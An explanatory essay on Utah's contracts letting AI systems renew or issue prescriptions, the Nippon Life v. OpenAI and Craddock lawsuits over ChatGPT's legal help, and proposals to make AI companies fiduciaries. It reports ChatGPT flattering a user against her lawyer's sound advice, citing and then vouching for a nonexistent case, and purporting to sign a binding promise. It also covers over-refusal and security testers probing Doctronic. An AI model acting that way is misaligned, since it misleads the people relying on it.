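Utah has begun to authorise AI systems for particular medical tasks, under contracts that set conditions in advance. By contrast, no medical regulator had approved the chatbot whose advice Winters is suing over. In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Since October, an AI from Nolla Health has also issued new prescriptions for acne.

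### How the state relaxes its rules

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so an AI that approved a prescription renewal by itself would normally be practicing without authorization. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, which for medicine usually means the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months at first, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

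The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps. A company submits a short proposal and then a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages, which outside clinicians and technical experts review. Officials try the product and look for ways to make it fail. The company also gives the office its customer terms and insurance policy before they agree on the contract, which the office publishes.

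Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025. The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), commits the Division not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows its safety plan. This promise covers only prescription renewals, and the contract gives no protection to Doctronic's free chatbot, which answers health questions.

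### What the two systems do

Doctronic's AI can only continue a treatment that a licensed professional has already chosen, such as blood pressure tablets for a man whose prescription has run out.

1. He proves his identity and photographs the label on his old bottle.
2. The AI checks the label against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
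3. The AI asks whether the tablets are working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to his pharmacy. Otherwise it refers him to a physician.

The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the price at $4 per renewal.

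Nolla's AI has a larger role, because it assesses patients who have no prescription yet. It chooses from a list of preapproved treatments based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to a fixed set of questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI cannot prescribe anything outside that list. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

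### How the rules limit irreversible harm

The office's stated policy is to be more reluctant to test an AI where a mistake could do serious or lasting damage, and the choice of drugs reflects this most directly. Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The wrong treatment will probably irritate the skin, which usually recovers when the patient stops using it. The AI may not prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

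An AI that prescribes only from a list of safe drugs can still make a wrong diagnosis. Some skin cancers look like a spot that will not heal, and a patient could spend months treating one with acne cream. The delay could harm the patient even though the cream itself would do little damage. The patient's safety depends on the AI detecting that it cannot handle the case and referring the patient to a doctor.

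Doctronic's list excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, but still includes riskier drugs than Nolla's, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. A patient who should no longer take them may bleed into the brain, and one who runs out may have a stroke, so wrongly renewing or refusing a prescription can cause permanent harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

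In that May memorandum, the office proposed that the AI ask patients on these drugs about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal. Patients who gave any worrying answer would go to a physician. The office also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Flecainide has since been removed from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

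Both trials also reduce human review in stages.

| | Doctronic's original contract | Nolla's plan |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves every prescription before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient, with daily reviews |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

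The state has since changed the first stage for Doctronic, which must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to the next stage. Easy renewals of cholesterol tablets therefore no longer count towards letting the AI renew blood thinners on its own.

The state describes stricter stages for Nolla than the company does. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after "hundreds of cases" in which the physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI missed no case it should have refused. A first stage of 100 patients would probably not produce that many cases. The state describes weekly reviews in the second stage, then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

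### Who pays if the AI is wrong

The Doctronic contract preserves patients' right to sue and requires the company to cover any claims against the two state agencies. A harmed patient could sue Doctronic, or possibly the physician whose name is on the prescription. The office calls this physician the prescriber of record and says the usual licensing standards still apply.

In the contract, the Division agreed not to use its rules on unprofessional conduct to discipline physicians who merely let the AI issue renewals in their names, with no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue such a physician, but the state has given up a sanction that might have made the physician check the AI more carefully.

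Doctronic's original customer terms also disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so the cap would have been $200 for nearly everyone. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now reports that its contracts forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. OpenAI's terms contain a similar cap, but a court will have to decide whether that cap is valid, and only after someone has been hurt.

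The office also requires companies to have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's clinical risks, or to self-insure, before they enrol a patient. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) praises the insurance requirement for closing "the accountability loop". But the contract Doctronic signed in 2025 has no insurance clause, only a general duty to have enough financial resources.

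Self-insurance is a weak substitute for ordinary insurance because the company pays claims out of its own money. If a start-up fails, its patients could be in the same position as the steelworkers whose advisers were insolvent. Ordinary insurance may not be enough either. If it covers only claims made during the policy year, as the pension advisers' insurance did, there may be nobody to compensate a patient who discovers the harm after the trial ends. The office could prevent this by requiring cover to continue for several years after the trial and by setting a minimum amount of cover, which its published conditions do not do.

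### Reports and results so far

Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it becomes aware of. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and a physician must then go back to approving every prescription. Both companies can report harm only if they learn of it, and a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell them.

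According to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months after Doctronic's launch. Where physicians had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later stages.

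The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair standard because doctors often disagree about treatment. The slides also describe the AI as generally too cautious, which is safer than too little caution but may leave some patients without medicine they need.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. The percentage doesn't show how serious the disagreements were in the remaining cases, up to one in 25. They could be about the strength of a cream or a missed cancer.

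### Objections from doctors, lawyers and security testers

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. Its members had learned of the contract only after the system was live. They argued that every prescription renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

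The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the trial and that a physician still approved every renewal. The physician's approval is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but under the contract it was always meant to end. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raises this objection, warning that human review will become intermittent instead of continuous. The state has since given a working group from the board a role in vetting new proposals.

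Critics also object that Doctronic's AI can work without the patient's full medical record. If the man with high blood pressure has developed kidney disease and does not mention it, the dispensing records will not show it. The office considered requiring access to medical records but recommended that Doctronic only encourage it. It pointed out that pharmacists already give emergency refills using dispensing records alone, and that busy clinicians often approve renewals with little individual review. A requirement could also exclude many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no regular primary care provider.

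These arguments about access are strong, but the office's case for the drug list is less convincing. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memorandum it proposes compulsory blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to manipulate Doctronic's system. The office replied that the trial's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that the system cannot dispense controlled substances. This reply is more reassuring about patients who answer honestly than about those who hide that a doctor has stopped a drug, because the dispensing records may still show the prescription as active.

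In the report by ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke says that Utah can relax its own laws but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The office replied that its contracts do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but this does not settle whether the system needs approval.

### Whether a sample would catch a rare severe error

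Suppose Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and makes a severe error in one of every 10,000. A physician reviews a random 10% of them, the state's minimum for its monthly audits, and recognises 80% of the severe errors in that sample. With p for the error rate, s for the share reviewed and d for the physician's chance of recognising an error, the chance of catching at least one severe error in n prescriptions is

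1 − (1 − psd)ⁿ.

The physician would have a 0.8% chance of catching at least one severe error in a week and a 34% chance in a year, although the AI would make about five severe errors in that year. On average, the AI would make 1/(sd) = 12.5 severe errors by the time the physician caught the first. That average does not depend on how rare the errors are, but rarer errors take longer to accumulate. Here, 12.5 errors would take about 125 weeks, more than twice the length of the trial.

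The earlier stages would probably not reveal the problem either, because the chance of even one such error is about 1% among the first 100 patients and about 5% among the first 500. Targets for agreement do not help much. In a similar trial of psychiatric prescription renewals by the company Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 99% of 1,000 cases. The AI could meet that target with nine disagreements, even if one of them concerned a fatal mistake.

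Random samples catch common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If a software update made the AI choose badly in 2% of cases, the same weekly review would have an 80% chance of catching at least one bad choice in the first week.

The physician could catch more of the severe errors without doing more work by reviewing the riskiest cases. If 80% of severe errors fall in the riskiest tenth of cases, such as those with conflicting answers or unclear photographs, reviewing that tenth would catch 64% of severe errors instead of 8%. The review would still happen after the prescription had gone out, which is acceptable for an acne cream but may be too late for a blood thinner. For drugs that can cause sudden, permanent harm, the state should therefore keep requiring a physician to approve each renewal before it goes out, however often physicians have agreed with the AI.

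### A licence for an AI system

The trials are temporary, and Utah is considering what might replace them. One idea in the slides for the medical board is to license AI systems roughly the way states license doctors. The Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would continue to enforce standards afterwards.

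The comparison with a doctor's residency no longer holds when the company changes its model. A hospital can assume that a doctor who finishes training in June will have much the same skills in July, but an update can change how an AI handles every patient overnight. Under its contract, Doctronic is expected to use clinical outcomes to train the AI further, but the system does not have to return to the first stage after a major change. A licence would have to apply to a particular version of the system, with a new period of physician approval whenever an update could affect its clinical decisions.

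## Nippon Life v. OpenAI and advice to reopen a settled case

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped Graciela Dela Torre try to reopen a disability claim she had settled a year earlier. Nippon Life, her opponent in that dispute, is seeking about $10.3 million. Dela Torre is not a party to the suit. Utah, by contrast, waives its licensing law for companies that accept conditions in advance.

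### Why settled cases stay closed

A settlement is a contract in which one side usually pays and the other signs a release, giving up any further claims about the dispute. The parties then normally ask the court to dismiss the lawsuit "with prejudice", which stops the claimant from bringing the same claim again.

This finality also benefits claimants, because the other side pays for it. An insurer that expects a lawsuit to cost it $140,000 in damages and legal fees would pay up to that amount to end the case for good. If there were a 30% chance that the claimant could reopen the case and cause the same expense again, the insurer would pay no more than $98,000.

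Courts still allow exceptions. Under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge may reopen a final judgment on six grounds:

1. A mistake, surprise or excusable neglect.
2. New evidence that the party could not have found in time with reasonable diligence.
3. Fraud or misconduct by the opposing party.
4. The judgment is void.
5. Someone has already satisfied the judgment, or a court has reversed an earlier judgment on which it was based.
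6. Any other reason that justifies relief, which courts reserve for extraordinary circumstances.

A party who relies on any of the first three grounds must apply within a year. A lawyer's bad advice is not one of the grounds. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), the US Supreme Court held that clients are generally bound by the acts of the lawyers they choose, and that a client whose lawyer was careless should sue the lawyer.

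### Dela Torre's motion and the filings that followed

Most of the public facts come from the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), and no court has tested its account of what ChatGPT wrote. Dela Torre had carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and Nippon paid her disability benefits from 2019 until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and had lawyers representing her when she settled on 2 January 2024. The court dismissed the case with prejudice on 24 January.

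A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement because it might rest on errors and omissions. He replied that there were no such errors and that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT concluded that he was, because the letter invalidated her feelings and dismissed her perspective. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

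On 22 January 2025, two days before the one-year limit, she filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted. It relied on the third ground of Rule 60(b), alleging that her own lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. But that ground covers misconduct by the opposing party, not by a party's own lawyer. The motion also presented the settlement's terms as new evidence because she had received the full document late, although she could have asked to read it before signing. The judge denied the motion three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

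Dela Torre filed another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case. She also started a second lawsuit against two other companies and added Nippon to it in March 2025. Over the next year she filed 44 motions and similar documents in that case, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. Nippon alleges that she used ChatGPT for all of these filings and that they served no legitimate purpose. The ruling that Nippon quotes concerns only the motion to reopen, though some commentators say the courts found that the other filings served no legitimate purpose.

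One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. No such decision exists, though the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011, also about an arbitration clause. When someone later asked ChatGPT about the South Carolina decision, it said it knew the case and gave a summary. Dela Torre could therefore have checked the citation with ChatGPT and still believed it was genuine.

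### Nippon's three claims

Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026, seeking $300,000 for legal costs and other losses and $10 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages sought are 33 times the losses, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the losses would be constitutional. Even if Nippon won completely, it would therefore probably receive less than $3 million.

Nippon's first claim is tortious interference with a contract, which requires it to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally persuaded Dela Torre to break it. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew because she had described the settlement to ChatGPT. It also relies on a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, against the game's rules. The maker of that program knew its customers were breaking their contracts, whereas few people use ChatGPT to break a settlement.

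Nippon's own account also weakens this claim. Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement before she showed ChatGPT his reply, and Nippon describes her as driven by "sustained animosity". Nippon has better evidence that ChatGPT increased the number of filings. She had no legal training and said that she had trouble using her hands, so she could hardly have written so much without help.

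The second claim is that OpenAI aided an abuse of process, the use of a court's powers for a purpose they were not designed for. Illinois courts interpret the claim narrowly, and filing a hopeless lawsuit is usually not enough. Nippon's best example is the subpoena, which demanded surveillance records and confidential legal communications within five days, more than a year after the case had closed.

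The third claim is that OpenAI broke the Illinois Attorney Act, which forbids anyone without a licence to practise law.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all three claims. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, described both sides' arguments.

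Kalish accuses OpenAI of trying to benefit from two conflicting positions, praising ChatGPT for widening access to justice while describing it as a system that merely predicts words. The positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. But if OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as legal help, it can hardly call users' reliance on that help unforeseeable.

Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitors its chats. Nippon also quotes OpenAI's statement that other AI agents, which had hacked into a company, were "hyperfocused" on a goal. This quotation does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the woman's settlement.

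### Whether a company can practise law through software

Illinois courts define the practice of law to include preparing court papers and, in general, giving clients any advice connected with the law. People may do their own legal work. But Kalish points out that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law, so her right to represent herself does not automatically protect OpenAI.

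Earlier cases suggest that the argument about personhood is weaker than it sounds, because courts have treated the work of computer programs as unlicensed legal practice. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a company had practised law without a licence in California through a website that prepared bankruptcy forms and chose which property customers should try to keep. In 1999 a Texas judge reached a similar conclusion about the program *Quicken Family Lawyer*, but the state legislature soon changed the law to allow such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

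OpenAI can distinguish these cases because both companies sold software specifically for legal work. Nippon may also have chosen the wrong statute. Kalish notes that Illinois has had a separate ban on corporations practising law since 1917, which looks like a better fit, but Nippon did not use it.

Nippon's claim is also harder to make because Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the licensing law limited who could represent a client "for his protection against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". That reasoning protects Dela Torre. Nippon can answer that such laws also protect the courts, a purpose that *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) also recognises. But the part of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes punishes unlicensed practice as contempt of court, and Nippon would still have to show that someone in its position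 may sue over a breach.

### Why the opponent is suing

If a human lawyer had filed these motions for Dela Torre, Nippon would have had a simpler remedy. A federal statute lets judges order lawyers to pay the other side's extra costs if they unreasonably multiply proceedings. Judges can also penalise lawyers for signing frivolous filings. This risk gives a lawyer a personal reason to refuse a hopeless motion, even when the client would pay for it.

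Only Dela Torre answers to the judge for her filings, because ChatGPT does not sign them. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) notes that Nippon did not sue her. Nippon presumably had a good claim against her for breaking the settlement, but she describes herself as impoverished and probably could not pay $300,000.

Another advantage of suing OpenAI is that Nippon never accepted ChatGPT's terms of use, so it is not bound by the disclaimers and damages cap that OpenAI could use against Dela Torre. An AI company may therefore be more exposed to liability to its users' opponents than to the users who took its advice.

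### What Dela Torre could claim

A lawyer owes a client loyalty, competence and confidentiality. Loyalty would have required telling the client that the case was over, even if the lawyer could have charged for 20 more motions. Nippon alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, which would be a similar conflict of interest, but the complaint does not show that this design produced the advice. A competent lawyer would at least have noticed that the third ground of Rule 60(b) did not fit the case.

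A malpractice suit against a lawyer is usually a negligence claim, so the client must first show that the lawyer owed a duty of care. This can be surprisingly easy. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman whose husband had been paralysed after hospital treatment asked a lawyer whether they could sue. After one free meeting, he told her he did not think they had a case. She believed him, and the deadline for suing passed. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that a lawyer-client relationship arises when someone seeks and receives legal advice from a lawyer in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga thinks ChatGPT's conduct would probably have met this test if it had been a person.

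The Togstads also had to prove that their lawsuit against the hospital and doctor would have succeeded, which lawyers call the "case within a case". They did, and recovered about $650,000. Most American courts require the claimant to show that success was more likely than not, whereas English courts usually award damages in proportion to the lost chance of success. The table shows the difference for a client whose lawyer missed the deadline on a $100,000 claim.

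| Chance that the claim would have succeeded | Usual American award | Usual English award |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 40% | Nothing | $40,000 |

Dela Torre would recover nothing for the motion's failure under either rule, because good advice would not have reopened her case. The irreversible decision was the settlement, which she had made with human lawyers a year before she asked ChatGPT about it. She could claim only the costs of the attempt, such as filing fees, any penalties and the fees of lawyers who had to repair the damage. OpenAI could reply that her lawyer had already given her the right answer in writing.

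If her accusation about the blank signature page was true, ChatGPT's advice could have done more harm, because her best remedy would probably have been a malpractice claim against her former lawyer. In Illinois, a client has two years to file such a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury. A person who spends those two years suing the wrong opponent can permanently lose a good claim. The man who missed his immigration appeal is in a similar position to the Togstads, except that a court could not compensate him by giving him the right to stay.

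### The loss of confidentiality

Dela Torre may also have given up some protection for her lawyer's letter when she uploaded it to ChatGPT. Attorney-client privilege normally prevents American courts from forcing clients to reveal their lawyers' advice, but clients can lose it by showing the advice to someone else. Nippon may have learned of the letter some other way, but its complaint describes both the letter and ChatGPT's reply.

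Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) describes two federal rulings from 10 February 2026 that differed on whether material people had produced with chatbots was protected. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge ruled that a criminal defendant's documents from Claude were not protected because Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge protected a self-represented woman's ChatGPT material under a rule that covers preparation for litigation.

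*Designed to Cross*, by the attorney Eran Kahana, treats Dela Torre's position as closer to Heppner's. That is plausible for the letter, which she uploaded before she began representing herself, but *Warner* fits her later drafts better. A user can't be expected to know this before uploading a document, and once an opponent has read it, the disclosure can't be undone.

### Blaming the design

Kahana argues that Nippon should have treated ChatGPT as a defective product. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. He would require an AI system to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation, keep a record of how it reached its answers, and tell the user when it lacks information about the court's rules or the state of the case. Courts would then not have to decide whether software can practise law, and developers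 would have one standard to meet instead of a separate dispute over every conversation.

The refusal rule would block good advice as well as bad. "You signed a release, so you cannot reopen this case" is also a legal conclusion about a particular user, and it was the answer Dela Torre needed. Her first question might not have triggered the rule, because she asked whether her lawyer was gaslighting her. On Nippon's account, ChatGPT criticised how the letter treated her feelings, not its statement of the law. That resembles the flattery Scott Winters alleges in his suit over medical advice.

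Kahana's third safeguard is more promising. He writes that ChatGPT lacked the information that the case was closed, but Nippon alleges that Dela Torre had provided it. If so, the chatbot needed to use the facts it already had. Before drafting anything in a closed case, it could go through the permitted grounds and deadlines for reopening it and explain which, if any, the user's facts might satisfy.

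A product liability claim in Illinois would also face an obstacle that Kahana does not address, because Nippon's legal fees are pure economic loss. In *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), the state's supreme court held that a claimant generally cannot recover such loss from the maker of a defective product through negligence or strict liability.

In *Architectural Negligence*, a later post for Stanford Law School, Kahana compares the case to two March 2026 verdicts against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and a California jury awarded $6 million over addictive design. He considers the legal setup identical. But those cases concerned harm to the platforms' own users, so they would support a claim by Dela Torre better than one by Nippon.

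### Self-representation and affordable help

The main argument for letting chatbots give legal help is that many people have no lawyer. Pierga reports that people representing themselves filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Courts interpret these people's filings generously but expect them to follow the same rules as lawyers. According to two studies that Kalish cites, more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants now contain writing that detection software flags as AI-generated.

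That figure measures how often people use AI, not whether it helps them. Escher and colleagues cite a finding that litigants who draft court papers with AI fare worse. This is a reason for caution, but people with weaker cases may also be more likely to use AI. In experiments with 288 people in 2025, Schneiders and colleagues found that participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know which was which. Participants who knew the source were about equally willing to follow either, whereas Dela Torre knew the source and preferred the chatbot.

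Courts have so far dealt with the errors mainly by disciplining litigants, the people least able to spot them. A Missouri appeals court ordered one litigant to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases. In January 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois declined to penalise a man suspected of citing such cases, but reminded litigants that "accuracy and honesty matter".

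Some courts offer their own chatbots. Alaska's court system worked with the company LawDroid on one for people without lawyers, and a federal court in New York has a virtual assistant that explains its procedures. A court can limit such a tool to its own rules and keep it up to date. But Pierga warns that courts are short of the money these projects need. A guide to procedure also would not cover whether someone should accept a settlement.

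### A business owner's suit and New York's bill

In July 2026, the owner of a bridal design business sued OpenAI over her own losses from ChatGPT's legal help (*Craddock v. OpenAI*). She had paid for a premium subscription. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that she sent manufacturers confidentiality agreements drafted by ChatGPT. She alleges that gaps in the agreements left her designs exposed. If a manufacturer copies and publishes a secret design, no later contract can make it secret again.

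Craddock received the advice herself, so she avoids Nippon's main difficulty. She accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting what ChatGPT could do, failing to warn her and breaking consumer protection laws in California and Colorado. Her claim is weak on proof of loss, because the reported allegations concern commercial risk and delay and do not include a manufacturer taking a design. She would need to show that a properly drafted agreement would have prevented a measurable loss, much as a malpractice claimant must.

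She also claims breach of contract. During a conversation that lasted from midnight to 5 a.m., she asked ChatGPT to sign a promise to tell the truth and keep her information confidential, and it produced what it called a binding electronic signature. American law allows software to make contracts, but only if its action is legally attributable to the person or company it is supposed to bind. OpenAI can argue that it never authorised ChatGPT to sign anything on its behalf. The conversation may also hurt her other claims, because it shows that she already doubted the chatbot's honesty.

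A bill in New York would give such users a more direct claim. Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that the bill would stop chatbots from giving substantive advice in law or any other licensed profession, and let users sue if the advice harmed them. Telling users that they were talking to a "non-human chatbot" would be no defence. The bill passed a state senate committee in February 2026. It goes further than California's ban on posing as a health professional because it covers the advice itself. It also avoids the dispute over personhood, since its test is whether the response would be unlawful if a human gave it.

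The bill would not help Nippon, which was not the user, and Dela Torre would still have to prove a loss. The bill might also lead companies to block legal questions altogether. According to Nippon, OpenAI already adopted a milder restriction on 29 October 2025, when it changed its policies to prohibit tailored legal advice. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* describes the change as a ban unless a licensed professional is involved. That condition is of little use to a tenant who has until Monday to answer an eviction notice and cannot afford a lawyer. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to respond, the tenant may miss the deadline and lose the home without a hearing.

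## The proposal to make AI companies fiduciaries

Graciela Dela Torre's lawyer owed her a fiduciary duty, so he had to tell her that her case was over even though she did not want to hear it. OpenAI, whose chatbot gave her an answer she liked better, had no clearly established duty of this kind. Some legal scholars propose imposing such a duty on AI companies, using an idea others first developed for search engines and social networks.

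### From social networks to AI advisors

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy, traces the idea to a 2001 article by Ian Kerr and to his own 2004 book. The law professor Jack Balkin developed the best-known version. Doctors and lawyers owe special duties over what clients tell them, because they encourage clients to trust them and clients cannot easily check their work. Balkin (2015) argued that many online companies are similar, because they invite users' trust while keeping their operations secret. He called them "information fiduciaries", though he thought their duties might be narrower than a doctor's. He also argued that governments could enforce such duties through privacy rules without violating the First Amendment.

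More than a dozen Democratic senators soon backed a bill based on the proposal, and even Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg sounded sympathetic, according to *Balkanization on Balkinization* (Pozen, 2019). But *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) argued that the proposal would distract lawmakers from the companies' market power and reliance on surveillance.

Khan and Pozen's main objection, in *Symposium*, is that Facebook's loyalties would be divided. Its directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Advertisers are the only customers who pay, so the company has little reason to put users first. Facebook also supplies a communications network, not expert judgment, and does not need most of the personal data it collects to run that network.

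Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the company would owe a fiduciary duty to its users, while its directors would continue to owe theirs to shareholders. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so they could not excuse a breach of the company's duty by showing that the breach was profitable. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already owe fiduciary duties to clients when they act as investment advisers, while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

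This is a good answer to the claim that the duties are legally incompatible, but it is less reassuring about whether companies will comply. Charles Schwab's robo-adviser already owed its clients a fiduciary duty during the conduct that led to its settlement with the SEC.

The proposal never became law. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that its supporters had chosen the wrong companies. Social networks have no defined purpose, and their users do not really delegate decisions to them or depend on them as a client depends on an advisor. AI companies, by contrast, market their systems as advisors and therapists. That answers part of Khan and Pozen's critique, because the bus driver wants a judgment about his own pension, and the chatbot cannot give one without his salary. Khan and Pozen's point about advertisers still applies to assistants that carry advertising.

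### When an AI company would owe the duty

Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system is described to users in its own output, and how they rely on it. A chatbot's statement that it is a retirement adviser could therefore create a duty. The company that provided the system to the user would owe that duty, which would cover only what the system had taken on. Standard terms of use could not remove the duty.

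Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act in another person's interest, and Lange argues that developers do this when they design an assistant to seem attentive and concerned. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is built for sensitive advice, invites users to share personal information and is meant for long-term use. The developer of a general-purpose assistant would normally be a fiduciary to someone who has used it for months and entrusted it with personal information.

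Scott Winters, who had used ChatGPT for about a year when he collapsed, would probably meet this test, but the woman who asked a single question about her eye might not. The US Labor Department's 1975 test for retirement advice has the same weakness when someone seeks advice only once. Marks's approach would suit the woman's case better if the product had been presented as a source of medical advice.

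*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes a narrower duty for developers and the companies that deploy their models. It would apply only when an AI agent acts for a user with delegated authority. The duty would cover an agent that transferred the bus driver's pension, but not a chatbot that persuaded him to transfer it himself, although he would lose the same amount.

Marks thinks courts can impose fiduciary duties on AI companies now, because they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships based on the facts of a case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think American judges are unlikely to derive such a duty from agency law and want Congress to legislate, starting with finance and healthcare. An English case gives some reason to doubt that courts would impose the duty. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who earned commission by arranging loans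 owed buyers no fiduciary duty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interests in the sale. An AI company could make the same argument, though it would be less convincing if its chatbot had assured the user that it was on their side.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, after publishing a draft in June. It applies to agents that shop, bank or manage accounts for people on large online platforms, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that only gives advice. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which explains the draft, lists "fiduciary-like" duties that users could not waive. An agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, and would have to act with the skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and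 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Risky agents without intentions

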